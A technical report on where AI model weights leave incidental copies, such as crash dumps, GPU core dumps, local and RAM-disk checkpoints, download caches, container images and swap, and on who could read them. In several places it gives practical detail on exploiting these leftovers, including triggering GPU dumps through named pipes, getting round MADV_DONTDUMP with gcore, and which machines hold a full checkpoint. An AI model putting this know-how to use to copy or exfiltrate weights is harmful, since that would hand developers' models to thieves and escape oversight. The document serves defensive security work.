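# Incidental copies of AI model weights in crash dumps, local drives and uncleared memory

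## Where model weights sit during a job, and what counts as an incidental copy

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and compatible code can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission. Developers who do not publish their models therefore keep the weights in a few guarded stores and limit who may read them.

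A model cannot run from there. To train it or use it to answer requests, software has to copy the weights across a network into servers, through the servers' drives and main memory, and into the memory of the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. Most of these copies are deliberate and temporary. Others are side effects, as when a program crashes and the operating system saves its memory to a file, or when a chip's memory still contains one job's data as the next job starts. These incidental copies are whole or partial copies of the weights outside the stores meant to hold them.

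### How large the weights are, and why someone would steal them

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Two bytes is a common choice in training. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 TB.

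Developers can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 5.6 TB at two bytes each. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights are in a 4-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, which reduces the total to about 1.4 TB. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, take up 1.56 TB. Some excess is normal, because 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the numbers and developers usually keep parts of a model at higher precision.

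Moonshot has published its model's weights and Mistral announced that it would do the same, so a thief would gain little by stealing either model. Their sizes are useful reference points because developers of closed models seldom disclose theirs. Mistral trained its model for roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs, which gives an idea of the work a thief would avoid by stealing a closed model's weights.

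RAND (2024), a research organisation's study of how to protect model weights, argued that weights are valuable because a thief has little left to do after stealing them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only computing power and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices are old, but training a model still costs far more than running it. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

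RAND considered weights easier to protect than architectures or training data. Files of several terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and most uses of a model do not require full read access, so a developer can place an interface that resists copying between the weights and the people who work with them. Incidental copies weaken both parts of this argument, because ordinary software has already duplicated the weights outside that interface. A thief would still have to find the copy and move it out.

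### The route from storage to the chip

Serving, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is the simpler of the two kinds of job. The official weight files sit on a shared storage system, where the operator intends them to stay, and a serving machine reads them over the network when it starts up. The transfer should leave nothing behind, but the receiving server may keep what it has read. According to NVIDIA's *Storage*, software in DGX GB200 systems can automatically save a copy of a dataset to the local NVMe drives (fast solid-state drives inside the server) the first time a program reads it from shared storage, so that later reads skip the network. NVIDIA describes this caching as transparent to users and applications, meaning they need not do anything and may not notice it. If the weight files come from the same storage, the software could presumably cache them too. A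 cached file has no fixed deletion date and stays as long as the cache has room and use for it.

The weights usually pass next through host memory, the server's main memory, and the loading program can release that space once the accelerators have their data. The weights then stay in global memory, the accelerator's large main memory, while the service runs, possibly for weeks. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels*, a chapter of its programming guide, states that data in global memory persist until the program frees the space or ends. Programmers can therefore rely on the data being usable until then, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the bytes are erased afterwards. Data that remain readable after their owner has released the space are called residual data, and they are one of the main sources of incidental copies.

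Finally, the weights reach the accelerator chip's many compute units, each of which has registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use, and a small, fast scratch area. OpenCL, a programming standard that works across manufacturers, calls the scratch area local memory. (NVIDIA calls it shared memory, and uses "local memory" for an overflow space that is physically in global memory.) A program running on the GPU, known as a GPU kernel, loads a small block of weights, multiplies it with the data being processed and moves on to the next block. The contents of registers and local memory serve no purpose once that GPU kernel has finished.

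These places could retain vastly different amounts of a model. The figures for the larger ones are for NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server with eight accelerators. *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, NVIDIA's guide to the same family of chips, gives the figures for a single compute unit.

| Place | Capacity | How much of a 2 TB model would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Local NVMe cache drives | 30.7 TB | 15 copies |
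| Host memory | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | about one copy, or two |
| Global memory, all eight accelerators | 2.3 TB | one copy |
| Global memory, one accelerator | 288 GB | about a seventh |
| Registers, one compute unit | 256 KB | about one part in 8 million |
| Local memory, one compute unit | 228 KB | about one part in 9 million |

A complete model can therefore be present on the drives, in host memory or across a server's global memory, but a single read of a compute unit's memory recovers only a small fragment.

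Training also writes weights from memory back to storage. The weights change at every step, and global memory must hold them along with gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) and optimizer states (running statistics that determine how those corrections are applied). Optimizer states often include a second, more precise copy of the weights. At intervals the job saves a checkpoint, a file of its current state from which it can resume after a failure. Primary checkpoints typically go to shared storage, but NVIDIA explains that a job can first write a temporary checkpoint to the local NVMe drives, which is faster, and transfer it afterwards. Operators want to keep the checkpoint in shared storage, but the temporary one is no longer needed after the transfer, nor is anything in global memory after the job ends.

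### Slices in training, whole models in serving

No single accelerator has room for a model of this size, so software splits the weights across several. The part held by each accelerator or machine is called a shard. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly published language model, explains that each GPU must fit its portion of the parameters, optimizer states, gradients and activations (intermediate results) in its own memory. Serving a model doesn't require gradients or optimizer states, so it takes fewer machines than training does.

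*Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on software for the later stages of training, describes a job that divides a model's weights among some machines and keeps complete copies on others. The model is GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and the job uses 64 accelerators in 16 machines of four. Eight of the machines train the model. They keep the weights at two bytes per parameter, about 1.5 TB in total, and divide the model's 78 layers into four consecutive stages, with 18 layers in the first and 20 in each of the others. Each stage is spread over two machines, so a single training machine holds roughly an eighth of the model, somewhat under 200 GB. The other eight machines run the model to generate the attempts at tasks that it is then trained on. Each of them has a complete copy at one byte per parameter, about 744 GB, spread over its four accelerators. An intruder who captured the memory of one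 of these machines would therefore get the entire model in working order, though at lower precision, rather than the fraction held by a training machine.

Larger models follow the same pattern when developers serve them. AMD tested a setup in which eight of its MI355X accelerators run Kimi K3 as a single instance, together holding all 1.56 TB of its weights. A server with eight of NVIDIA's older H200 accelerators has 1.1 TB of global memory, which is too little for Kimi K3, so the *Kimi K3* recipe for vLLM, a widely used serving program, recommends an H200 configuration that spans two servers. NVIDIA's DGX GB300 puts 72 accelerators and 20 TB of global memory in one rack, enough for the weights of twelve such models if nothing else needed the space.

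Timing matters as well as location. Served weights stay the same until the operator installs a new version, so shards collected on different days from different machines with the same setup would still fit together. Training keeps changing the weights, so shards from different moments belong to slightly different models. For both reasons, a serving machine is usually a better place to look for leftover weights, although a large training run involves more machines. It is harder to determine how many copies a real cluster leaves behind.

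### Where an incidental copy begins

An official checkpoint is not an incidental copy, however many the developer keeps, because someone decided to make it and someone can say where it is and who may open it. Weights in global memory are also not incidental while a job is using them, but they become incidental if the job ends and nothing overwrites them. A temporary checkpoint becomes incidental if it stays on the local drive after its transfer to shared storage. A core dump, which is a file of a program's memory that the system writes when the program crashes, is incidental from the start if that memory contained weights.

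Copies in automatic caches count as incidental, though the case is less clear because an administrator had to turn the caching on. Reading a file creates the copy as a by-product, and the person reading it may not know this.

RAND drew the boundary more widely. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". This category covers backups and researchers' local copies, which people make deliberately, as well as files kept by accident that nobody knows about. In RAND's examples, a thief took a laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members, and several companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Stray copies are evidently a common way to lose data, but none of these examples involved model weights.

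How much a copy matters depends on how much of the model it holds, how long it lasts, who can read it, and whether anyone knows it exists.

Incidental copies vary in how much of the model they contain and how long they last. A complete set of shards will run as a model, but a single shard will not. RAND flagged as an important question whether part of the weights is useful to an attacker by itself, but did not answer it. A copy can last for the fraction of a second that a GPU kernel takes to run, or for years in a forgotten file on a disk.

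As for readers, there are four to reckon with, and they need quite different opportunities.

- The next job on the machine, or another job sharing it, can read only what the hardware and its drivers fail to clear or keep apart. On the vulnerable GPUs in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals*, a security firm's disclosure from January 2024, any program with ordinary permission to use the GPU could do it.
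- An administrator can usually open the files on a server's drives and inspect the memory of running programs, and so needs no flaw at all. The experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.
- An intruder with a foothold, meaning control of some account or program inside the network, can read whatever that account can read. This may well include a folder of crash files even where it excludes the guarded store.
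- Someone handling a discarded drive has the object in hand and plenty of time. Built-in encryption, which the cache drives of the DGX B300 have, can defeat this person if the key is out of reach. It does nothing against a program on the running server, because an unlocked drive decrypts its contents for any software with permission to read them.

Nobody deletes, encrypts or monitors a copy they don't know exists. Systems also do not log when a GPU program reads leftover local memory, as Trail of Bits pointed out, so an owner may be unaware of both the copy and its theft.

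The same obscurity limits the evidence. Software documentation shows what a program writes under given settings, and laboratory experiments show what someone can recover under the conditions tested, but neither shows how often this happens in working clusters. Incident reports prove that a kind of leak has occurred, but not how many leaks went undiscovered. Failure records count crashes, so the number of copies must be inferred. Security guidance records what experts recommend, which may differ from what operators do.

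## What crash dumps and debugging snapshots write to disk

Operating systems and GPU drivers can save a crashed program's memory to help developers diagnose the crash. Whether the resulting core dump contains weights depends mostly on settings that the people running the model may never have looked at. Linux's rules for saving a server's host memory are separate from the GPU driver's rules for saving the accelerators' memory.

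### From a fatal signal to a file

By default, certain signals end a Linux program and produce a core dump (Linux man-pages, *core(5)*, 2026). A signal is a notice that the operating system sends to a running program, for instance because the program tried to use memory it has no right to use.

Linux then checks each program's size limit for dump files, and a limit of zero normally prevents the file. The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels) initially sets the limit to zero. But systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux servers, raises it to infinity early in the boot process. Distributions may reverse this. A complaint in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a version of its Linux in which a deliberately crashed service left no dump because the default limit was zero.

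A setting called core_pattern determines where the dump goes. If it contains an ordinary file name, the kernel writes the dump to the program's working directory, in a file named "core" by default. If it begins with a pipe symbol, the kernel starts a separate handler program and passes it the dump. The handler runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, and outside any container (an isolated environment for one application) the crashed program was in. Linux does not enforce the size limit on dumps that go to a handler, so the handler has to apply it.

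systemd-coredump, the crash handler that comes with systemd, gives the dump to a less privileged service, which logs the crash and saves the memory image in /var/lib/systemd/coredump. By default on a 64-bit machine, according to systemd's *coredump.conf(5)*, it compresses each dump, saves no more than 32 GiB of it, limits all dumps together to 10% of the disk and leaves at least 15% of the disk free. A cleanup job deletes the files after a few days.

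A 32 GiB file could hold less than 2% of a model with 2 TB of weights, but all of a model with 15 billion parameters at two bytes each. The handler logs when it truncates a dump, and some tools can still process a partial one, according to systemd's documentation. Administrators can raise, lower or remove the cap. A configuration file on one of Red Hat's servers lowers it to 1 GiB. The value "infinity" removes it, which would suit someone who needs complete dumps of a very large program.

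Even with storage set to "none", the handler writes the memory to disk, because it has to write the dump to a file before it can extract a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress at the time of the crash. It writes this file to the same directory as it would with storage on, then deletes it. The handler skips the write only if an administrator also sets the maximum size for processing to zero.

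A dump can also remain on disk after the container that produced it is gone, because systemd by default saves dumps from crashes inside containers on the host machine. Systemd removes log entries and dumps independently, so the log may not list every dump still on disk. Each log entry records the program's command line, environment variables and open files, which an intruder could use to identify dumps from a model server.

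Some systems use a different handler, such as the crash-reporting tool ABRT. In a 2016 Red Hat bug report, *'ulimit -c' is unlimited by default*, a contributor complained that systemd's change to an unlimited core file size had caused ABRT to create ordinary core files that users did not expect, as if ABRT were not installed.

### Which host memory the file contains

On Linux, each program has a filter that selects which kinds of memory go into a core dump. By default, the filter includes memory the program has allocated for itself and leaves out memory that mirrors a file on disk. A default core dump will therefore include the weights if the program read the weight file into allocated memory, but not if it mapped the file, in which case Linux loads each part only when the program first uses it.

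A dump from a crash during loading would usually contain more of the model than one from a crash a day later, when the program may have released the memory that held the weights. Core dumps never include memory-mapped I/O pages, through which programs address hardware devices, so an ordinary core dump should not contain the accelerators' global memory.

Linux does not write a dump if the user may run a program but not read its file, because the dump would contain a readable copy of the program. It does not make the same check for files the program has opened. A model server can therefore read weights from a store with restricted access, crash, and leave a copy of them in a crash dump in a directory with different permissions.

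Programmers can exclude regions of memory from dumps by marking them with a flag called MADV_DONTDUMP, and the dumps remain useful for finding most bugs. The flag prevents accidental copies, but an administrator who wants the weights can get around it. It only affects the software that writes the dump and does not stop anyone from reading the memory. A standard command, gcore, makes a core dump of a program that is still running, and AMD's debugger has an option, off by default, to include the marked regions.

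### GPU core dumps

The contents of accelerator memory reach the disk separately, through a GPU core dump. When a GPU kernel causes an error, such as using an illegal address, the hardware signals the GPU driver, which normally only marks the program's session on the GPU as unusable. NVIDIA's driver can also write a core dump. According to NVIDIA's debugger manual, *CUDA-GDB*, this feature is off until someone sets the environment variable CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION to 1.

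Once core dumps are turned on, the driver by default saves everything it can, "including all memory regions that it is able to access", according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. Weights occupy global memory, so anyone who turns the feature on with the default settings will get a file containing the program's share of the model. Flags can reduce what the driver saves. The table lists their names in NVIDIA's programming interface, without the common prefix.

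| Flag | What it does | Effect on weights in the file |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP_GLOBAL_MEMORY | Omits global memory | Removes nearly all of them |
| SKIP_SHARED_MEMORY | Omits the compute units' scratch areas | Removes small fragments |
| SKIP_LOCAL_MEMORY | Omits the overflow space that NVIDIA calls local memory | May remove small fragments |
| SKIP_CONSTBANK_MEMORY | Omits constant memory, which holds items such as a GPU kernel's parameters | Little or none |
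| SKIP_NONRELOCATED_ELF_IMAGES | Omits some copies of program code | None |
| SKIP_ABORT | Lets the host program continue after the dump | None, but avoids a host core dump |
| GZIP_COMPRESS | Compresses the file | None |
| FAULTED_CONTEXTS_ONLY | Omits GPU sessions that had no error | Leaves those of the failed session |
| LOG_ONLY | Logs the error and writes no file | Removes all of them |

By default, the driver aborts the host program after writing a GPU core dump. Linux treats the abort like any other crash and can write an ordinary core dump of that program. One fault can therefore save both accelerator memory and host memory, in separate files under separate rules.

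GPU dumps are also harder to find. The driver writes them to the program's working directory, and NVIDIA's documentation gives two different default names. The debugger's manual gives a name made up of the time, the host name and the process number, ending in ".nvcudmp", while the programming interface's documentation gives one that begins with "core.cuda". A script that searches for one pattern would miss the other. *CUDA coredump file corrupted*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes a file that follows the first pattern, with a twelve-character host name that looks like a container's identifier. Once the container is gone, it is hard to tell from such a name which machine or model the file came from.

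The limits and cleanup in systemd apply only to its own directory, so a GPU dump in a working directory stays there until someone deletes it or the directory disappears.

Developers can choose these settings inside their program, but if an environment variable for GPU dumps has a value before the GPU software starts, that value permanently overrides anything the program sets later. NVIDIA did this so that existing users of the variables would see no change. An operator can use the rule to impose safe settings on every program in a cluster, but a forgotten line in a launch script can also override a developer's choice to leave global memory out of the dump.

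Some configurations restrict the feature further. On GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts and isolates a job's data, NVIDIA supports GPU dumps only if the operator has selected a developer mode. Virtual GPUs also need explicit debugging support. But if several programs share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service and one triggers a dump, all the others fail too, and each writes its own dump if it has the feature on.

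### Skipping memory to save space

In *CUDA Core Dump* (August 2025), Kaichao You, a developer of the serving program vLLM, recommended GPU dumps for tracing illegal memory accesses. Ordinary error messages often attribute these errors to the wrong GPU kernel. A program serving a large model fills almost all GPU memory, so a full dump would run to hundreds of GiB, which he considered impractical. The settings he recommended omit global, shared, local and constant memory but keep enough information to identify the kernel that failed.

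NVIDIA's descriptions of the most important flag do not quite agree. According to the debugger's manual, the flag omits all global memory. The programming interface's documentation mentions only global data "that does not belong to any context", which could mean that the model's own data stays in the dump. A log in Kaichao You's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* supports the manual's description. With the flag set, the driver logged writing 0 bytes of global memory, although the test program, which was tiny, did have data on the GPU.

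The vLLM settings leave global memory out of the dump to save space, not to keep the weights secret. For now the same flag serves both purposes, but an engineer who suspects that the data on the GPU are corrupt has good reason to include global memory, and a large server has room for it. The cache drives of a DGX B300 could store about a hundred full dumps of one of its accelerators, so someone who leaves memory out only to save space may stop doing so there.

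The advice also affects how long a dump lasts. Many jobs run in containers, and when a job fails the container disappears with its files, so You suggested writing the dump to a persistent directory. With the recommended flags, the dump is small and excludes the model's weights. If an engineer copies the path but not the flags, the dump includes a shard of the model, which stays in that directory after the container is gone.

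You also advised against leaving GPU dumps enabled in production, because the extra checks slow GPU kernels, and recommended enabling them only once an error can be reproduced. If operators follow this advice, most GPU dumps will come from debugging sessions rather than live services. That reduces the number of dumps but doesn't make each one less sensitive, since engineers may need to load the same model to reproduce the fault.

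### Dumps of a program that has not crashed

A GPU program that hangs produces no error to trigger a dump, so NVIDIA also offers a user-triggered dump, which is off by default. When an operator turns it on, the driver opens a named pipe, a file-like channel between programs, for each GPU program that starts afterwards. Anyone who writes to the pipe causes the driver to dump that program's GPU state. You's demonstration triggered the dump by writing a megabyte of zeros.

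The skip flags apply here too, but unless someone has set them, the dump contains the same memory as a crash dump. Someone can therefore use the pipe to copy a running model's weights without attaching a debugger. Presumably the pipe's file permissions determine who can use it, so an operator who turns the feature on for a whole cluster should check them. NVIDIA's debugger can also save a dump on command without ending the program. Reading the file later doesn't require a GPU.

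Another setting writes nothing to disk. It stops the GPU when the error occurs and waits for someone to attach a debugger, leaving all of GPU memory intact. This avoids a lasting file, but the weights remain available on the halted machine until an engineer arrives.

### Faults that leave no GPU dump

Many failures produce no GPU dump, even with the feature on. The driver writes one when it can attribute an error to a particular GPU thread, which excludes hardware errors, including faults on the links between GPUs. Running out of GPU memory does not trigger a dump either, because it is a failed request to the driver, not a GPU malfunction. Some other errors, such as operations that a type of memory does not support, fail to trigger dumps on certain combinations of GPU and driver, as You found. According to NVIDIA, a dump may also fail if the GPU kernel finishes before the hardware detects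 the error, or if another debugging tool is attached.

The number of GPU failures in a cluster is therefore a poor estimate of the number of GPU dumps. Some of these failures can still produce an ordinary core dump if the host program aborts.

Dumps can also occur without a real bug. Programs that use several GPUs often map one GPU's memory into another's address space. If one program exits first during a shutdown, the others may try to read memory that no longer exists, and the driver treats this as an illegal access. These false alarms waste engineers' time, as You warned. If the dumps include global memory, they also write weight shards to disk from GPUs that were working properly.

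### AMD's equivalent

AMD's software writes a GPU dump to the working directory, named with "gpucore" and the process number, and then aborts the host program, which makes Linux write an ordinary dump too. Unlike NVIDIA's software, it has no separate switch for GPU dumps. The size limit for ordinary core dumps applies to both files, so a limit of zero prevents both. Because the limit applies to each file separately, the two together can take up twice as much space as an administrator expects. On a server where systemd has raised the limit to infinity, a GPU fault could produce a dump even if no one asked for one.

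AMD says the GPU dump records the state of the GPUs, their work queues and the groups of threads running on them, while the host dump records the host's state and memory. AMD does not say whether the GPU dump includes the contents of GPU memory. Without a test result, an operator should assume that it might.

AMD's debugger needs the GPU dump and the host dump combined, so a separate tool merges them into another file. AMD's procedure includes no stated step for deleting the originals. OPALX's *amd lumi debug*, a set of notes on debugging programs on the LUMI supercomputer, follows this procedure. The user removes the size limit, runs the program until it fails and merges the two files.

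### Snapshots and traces

Debugging also leaves behind files other than core dumps, some of which contain weight values while others only describe how a program used its memory.

If the operating system itself crashes, a Linux facility called kdump starts a small second kernel from reserved memory and saves the contents of host memory to a file. Without filtering, the file includes any weights in host memory. Operators commonly filter it with a tool called makedumpfile, which can drop the memory of ordinary programs and the cached contents of files, and with them most or all of the weights. Filtered or not, the file does not include the accelerators' global memory.

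CRIU, a Linux tool, saves a snapshot of a running program to disk so that the program can resume later or on another machine. It cannot handle NVIDIA GPU memory by itself, so NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint utility first copies the program's GPU memory into host memory, and CRIU then writes it to disk with the rest of the program's state. A snapshot of a model server made this way has to contain the weights, because the server could not resume without them. Operators make such snapshots deliberately, but the snapshots become incidental copies of the weights when nobody deletes them after the program resumes.

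Some training code saves tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work with, when it detects an error such as an invalid result. These files contain the tensors' actual values, but the programmer chooses which tensors to save. A file might contain only inputs and no weights, or the weights of a single layer, which are a small part of a model.

PyTorch, the software framework in which developers write many models, can record a memory snapshot to show why a program ran out of GPU memory. The snapshot lists the address and size of each block of memory and the code that requested it, but not the block's contents. PyTorch's communication traces record which transfers between accelerators started and finished, along with the size and type of the data, but also omit the data itself. Neither file contains any weights, though a memory snapshot could help someone interpret a captured memory image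 by showing where each block was.

### Where the files go next

The person who examines a dump often works on a different machine or for a different company. On Linux the first copy normally stays on the server, though other software may then collect it. An older version of systemd's handler service ran without network access, so it could not send dumps to another machine.

NVIDIA's driver can do this directly, because an operator can replace the file name with a command that receives the dump as the driver produces it. NVIDIA's example command compresses the data, but another could upload it. *GPU Core Dumps*, a guide for users of the data-processing system Apache Spark, describes how the cluster manager YARN automatically copies every file in a container's log directory to a distributed filesystem, including any GPU dumps a user directs there. Spark jobs rarely involve the largest models,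 but any log collector that takes every file would copy a dump containing a shard of one in the same way. People with access to the logs could then read weights they don't have permission to read.

Engineers also take dumps, or questions about them, to outsiders. The forum user with the ".nvcudmp" file had a 261 MB dump that the debugger could not open, and publicly posted its name, its size and part of the log. Anyone trying to help would naturally ask for the file next. Support staff expect to have dumps, as the complaint in Red Hat's tracker shows. Its writer wanted the zero limit removed because missing dumps made "our support work" harder. Support teams legitimately need dumps, and suppressing them makes faults slower to fix.

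On personal computers, the transfer may be automatic. *Core Dumps*, a guide from the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure, warns that Windows and macOS generally send crash memory to Microsoft and Apple. Most AI servers run Linux, so this concerns developers who load all or part of a model on their own machines. Once a dump reaches a vendor or a shared log store, the model's owner can no longer delete it without the recipient's help, and the recipient may not know that it contains weights.

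## Copies on local drives, in swap and in host memory

Normal operation also creates many copies of weights, without the crash or command that a dump requires. Training jobs save checkpoints close to the accelerators, serving software keeps models nearby so they load quickly, and Linux moves data from memory to a drive when memory runs short.

### Why weights end up on local machines

Training jobs save checkpoints locally because large clusters break down often. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes hardware failures every few hours in clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators. Google's customers could previously save a checkpoint to central storage only once every 30 minutes, and after a failure they waited up to 30 minutes for the machines to read it back. Keeping checkpoints in the machines' own memory cut recovery to under a minute,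 and the productive share of time on a 35,000-chip job rose by 6.59%.

Saving locally also keeps thousands of machines from writing to the shared storage system at once. NVIDIA's *Resiliency Features* gives both reasons and describes checkpoints saved on local SSDs or on RAM disks (file systems that keep their files in host memory).

Operators who serve models store weights on local drives to shorten start-up time. Those with many models often run each one only while it has requests, so their servers load and unload weights repeatedly. KAITO, a tool for running models on clusters, caches weights on a server's local NVMe drives if the server has any.

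How much time this saves is less clear. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The weights were already on a local drive, and loading them took only 5–11% of the time. In *Breaking the Ice* (2026), reading the weights from memory instead of fast SSDs shortened the whole start-up by about 4%. But a model with 2 TB of weights has about 70 times as much data to load as the largest model Kim and colleagues tested, so its operator probably has more to gain from keeping a copy nearby.

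### A checkpoint in three places

Google Cloud and its competitors now offer multi-tier checkpointing, which keeps copies of a checkpoint on the machine that made it, on other machines and in central storage. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* describes a version for Kubernetes, widely used software that runs containers across many machines.

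1. Each machine writes its part of the checkpoint to a RAM disk, which the training program uses like an ordinary folder.
2. A program called the Replicator, which runs on every machine, copies that part to one or more peers. It prefers a nearby peer with a fast connection, and adds a more distant one that is unlikely to fail at the same moment.
3. At intervals, the Replicator uploads a checkpoint to Cloud Storage. Google recommends an interval of 30 minutes or more.
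4. Once every machine has saved a newer checkpoint, the Replicator deletes the older ones, except any that it is still uploading.

If the training program crashes but the machines stay up, the files left behind depend on when it crashed. A crash during the first step leaves an unfinished file on the RAM disk, probably next to the previous complete one. A crash after the first step leaves the newest part of the weights on one machine, and a crash after the second step leaves it on two or three. The newest weights are not in the official store until the upload finishes.

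Local checkpoints persist after someone deletes the job's pods (the groups of containers it ran in), according to MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing*, a guide to Google's training code. The RAM disk that holds them belongs to a driver configured for the whole cluster rather than one job. A restarted job waits for the Replicator to clear stale and temporary files before it continues. If nobody restarts the job, or if it finished successfully, no newer checkpoint replaces the last one, which probably stays until an administrator deletes the driver's configuration or the machine reboots.

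In MaxText's worked example, a model with 70 billion parameters has a checkpoint of 840 GB, or 26.25 GB for each of 32 machines. The estimate allows 12 bytes per parameter, the same figure that Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave in *TierCheck* for a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running statistics. The weights account for a third of this, so a thief would need to take only 8.75 GB from each machine.

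Replication reduces the number of machines a thief needs to reach to collect a whole checkpoint. In Han and colleagues' design, each machine copies its part to the next one in a ring, so a thief would need only every second machine. The software also needs room for saves in progress, so NVIDIA's *Usage guide* calls for space for at least two parts per training process, one finished and one possibly incomplete, multiplied by the number of replicas.

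Han and colleagues designed their system for different kinds of failure, and their analysis also shows which copies remain after each. A software crash leaves the machine's own memory intact. A machine failure destroys that memory but not the peer's copy, and a power failure across a rack destroys both, because the peers are in the same rack. The system deletes old copies from memory only after all machines have uploaded a newer full checkpoint, so the old copies stay in memory longer if an upload stalls. Between full checkpoints it saves only compressed gradients, which are not a model by themselves.

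Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar system, which customers must opt in to. The sample code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 training steps and to central storage every 50. With these settings, four out of five checkpoints exist only in the cluster's memory, and an inventory of central storage would not list them. A separate memory-management program holds them, according to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*, so they should survive a crash of the training program.

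Other systems, including NVIDIA's and the one described in Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*, can save checkpoints to fast local storage before uploading them. If that storage is an NVMe drive, a checkpoint survives a reboot or a power failure, and a faulty server may be sent for repair with the checkpoint still on it. NVIDIA's software automatically removes outdated and incomplete local checkpoints, but presumably only while a job is running.

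### Download caches and container images

Download tools keep files to avoid fetching them again. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that its library stores models under the user's home directory by default and never deletes them automatically. When a model's publisher releases a new version, the library downloads the changed files and keeps the old ones. A sample listing in the documentation includes a model that had been on the drive for two years. Versions share identical files, but retraining changes the weight files, so each retrained version adds roughly a full copy.

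The library has tools for listing and deleting what it has stored, but a user has to run them, and on a shared server each user may have a separate cache. Most models on Hugging Face are public, so these copies matter mainly where a company uses the library for private models or has internal tools that work the same way.

Weights can also reach a machine in a container image, the package from which the machine starts a container. An operator can build the weights into this image as one or more of its layers. Kubernetes can also mount a separate image that holds only data, a feature that became stable in version 1.36. *KEP-4639* (2024), the design for this feature, lists model weights among its intended uses. The machine downloads the data image, unpacks it into a directory and gives the container read-only access.

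The image stays on the machine after the pod ends. Kubernetes' regular image clean-up skips images that a pod still refers to, so the end of the pod only makes the image eligible for removal. Kubernetes keeps the image until then so that the next pod on that machine can start from the existing copy. CNCF's *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (2025) describes how CRI-O, one of the programs that run containers for Kubernetes, stores these packages in a dedicated directory apart from ordinary images. An administrator who searches only the usual image directory would miss them.

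### Half-written, converted and compiled files

An interrupted download can leave part of a weight file behind. One Rust program, whose source code is on Docs.rs, checks model caches for files that are smaller than they should be and for temporary files ending in ".chunked.part". A partial file may still contain most of a shard. The weights in it are the same as those in the complete file, although software may refuse to load it without repair.

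Converting a model to another file format, or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely), creates a second set of files, and engineers often keep the first. The quantized version is smaller and therefore easier to move. If a conversion fails midway, the partial output stays on the drive unless the tool or the engineer deletes it.

Compiled versions of a model can look like copies of its weights but hold much less. The serving program vLLM translates a model's code into GPU kernels and caches the result on the local drive to make the next start faster. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found 34 MB of compiled code, compared with roughly 15 GB of weights at two bytes per parameter. Such a cache contains instructions for running the model, but not the weights. However, a compiler that builds the weights into its output would leave a full copy.

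### Swap

Linux manages memory in pages, usually of 4 KB. When memory runs short, it can move pages that no program has used recently to swap space on a drive, and load them back when a program needs them. If a model server reads its weights into ordinary memory and then copies them to the accelerators, the originals may sit unused for days, so they are good candidates for swap. Linux does not swap out the pages of a mapped weight file, because it can discard them and read the file again.

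Locked memory does not go to swap either. Accelerators copy data from host memory by its physical address, without involving the processor, and would read the wrong data if Linux had moved a page in the meantime. Software therefore pins the memory it uses for these transfers, which fixes it in place. ServerlessLLM, a serving system that Kim and colleagues used in their tests, keeps its copy of the model files in pinned memory. That copy takes up a good deal of host memory but will not reach the drive through swap.

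Unless the operator prevents it, files on a RAM disk can be swapped to a drive, including a checkpoint meant to stay in memory. Kubernetes guards against this for its own memory-backed volumes with the noswap setting, which Linux officially supports from version 6.3. According to Kubernetes' *Swap memory management*, an older system without the setting logs a warning and continues running.

Until recently, Kubernetes administrators turned swap off. FAUN.dev's *Tuning Linux Swap for Kubernetes* reported that version 1.34 made swap support on Linux official. Kubernetes' agent on each machine still won't start with swap on unless an administrator sets it to tolerate swap, and even then pods get none by default. An administrator can choose a mode called LimitedSwap, which gives swap only to pods in the "Burstable" class, broadly those that may use more memory than they reserve. High-priority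 pods and pods whose memory reservation equals their limit get no swap. An operator who gives a model server a fixed amount of memory therefore keeps it out of swap, perhaps unintentionally. Kubernetes (2025) explained that an earlier mode without such limits was removed because it could make the machine unstable.

LimitedSwap also limits each container's swap in proportion to the memory it reserves. On a machine with 40 GiB of swap for pods, a model server that reserves half the memory could use 20 GiB, enough for about 1% of a 2 TB model, in pages with no obvious order. Programs outside Kubernetes' containers can use swap whatever mode the administrator chooses, so a model server that runs directly on the machine doesn't have these protections.

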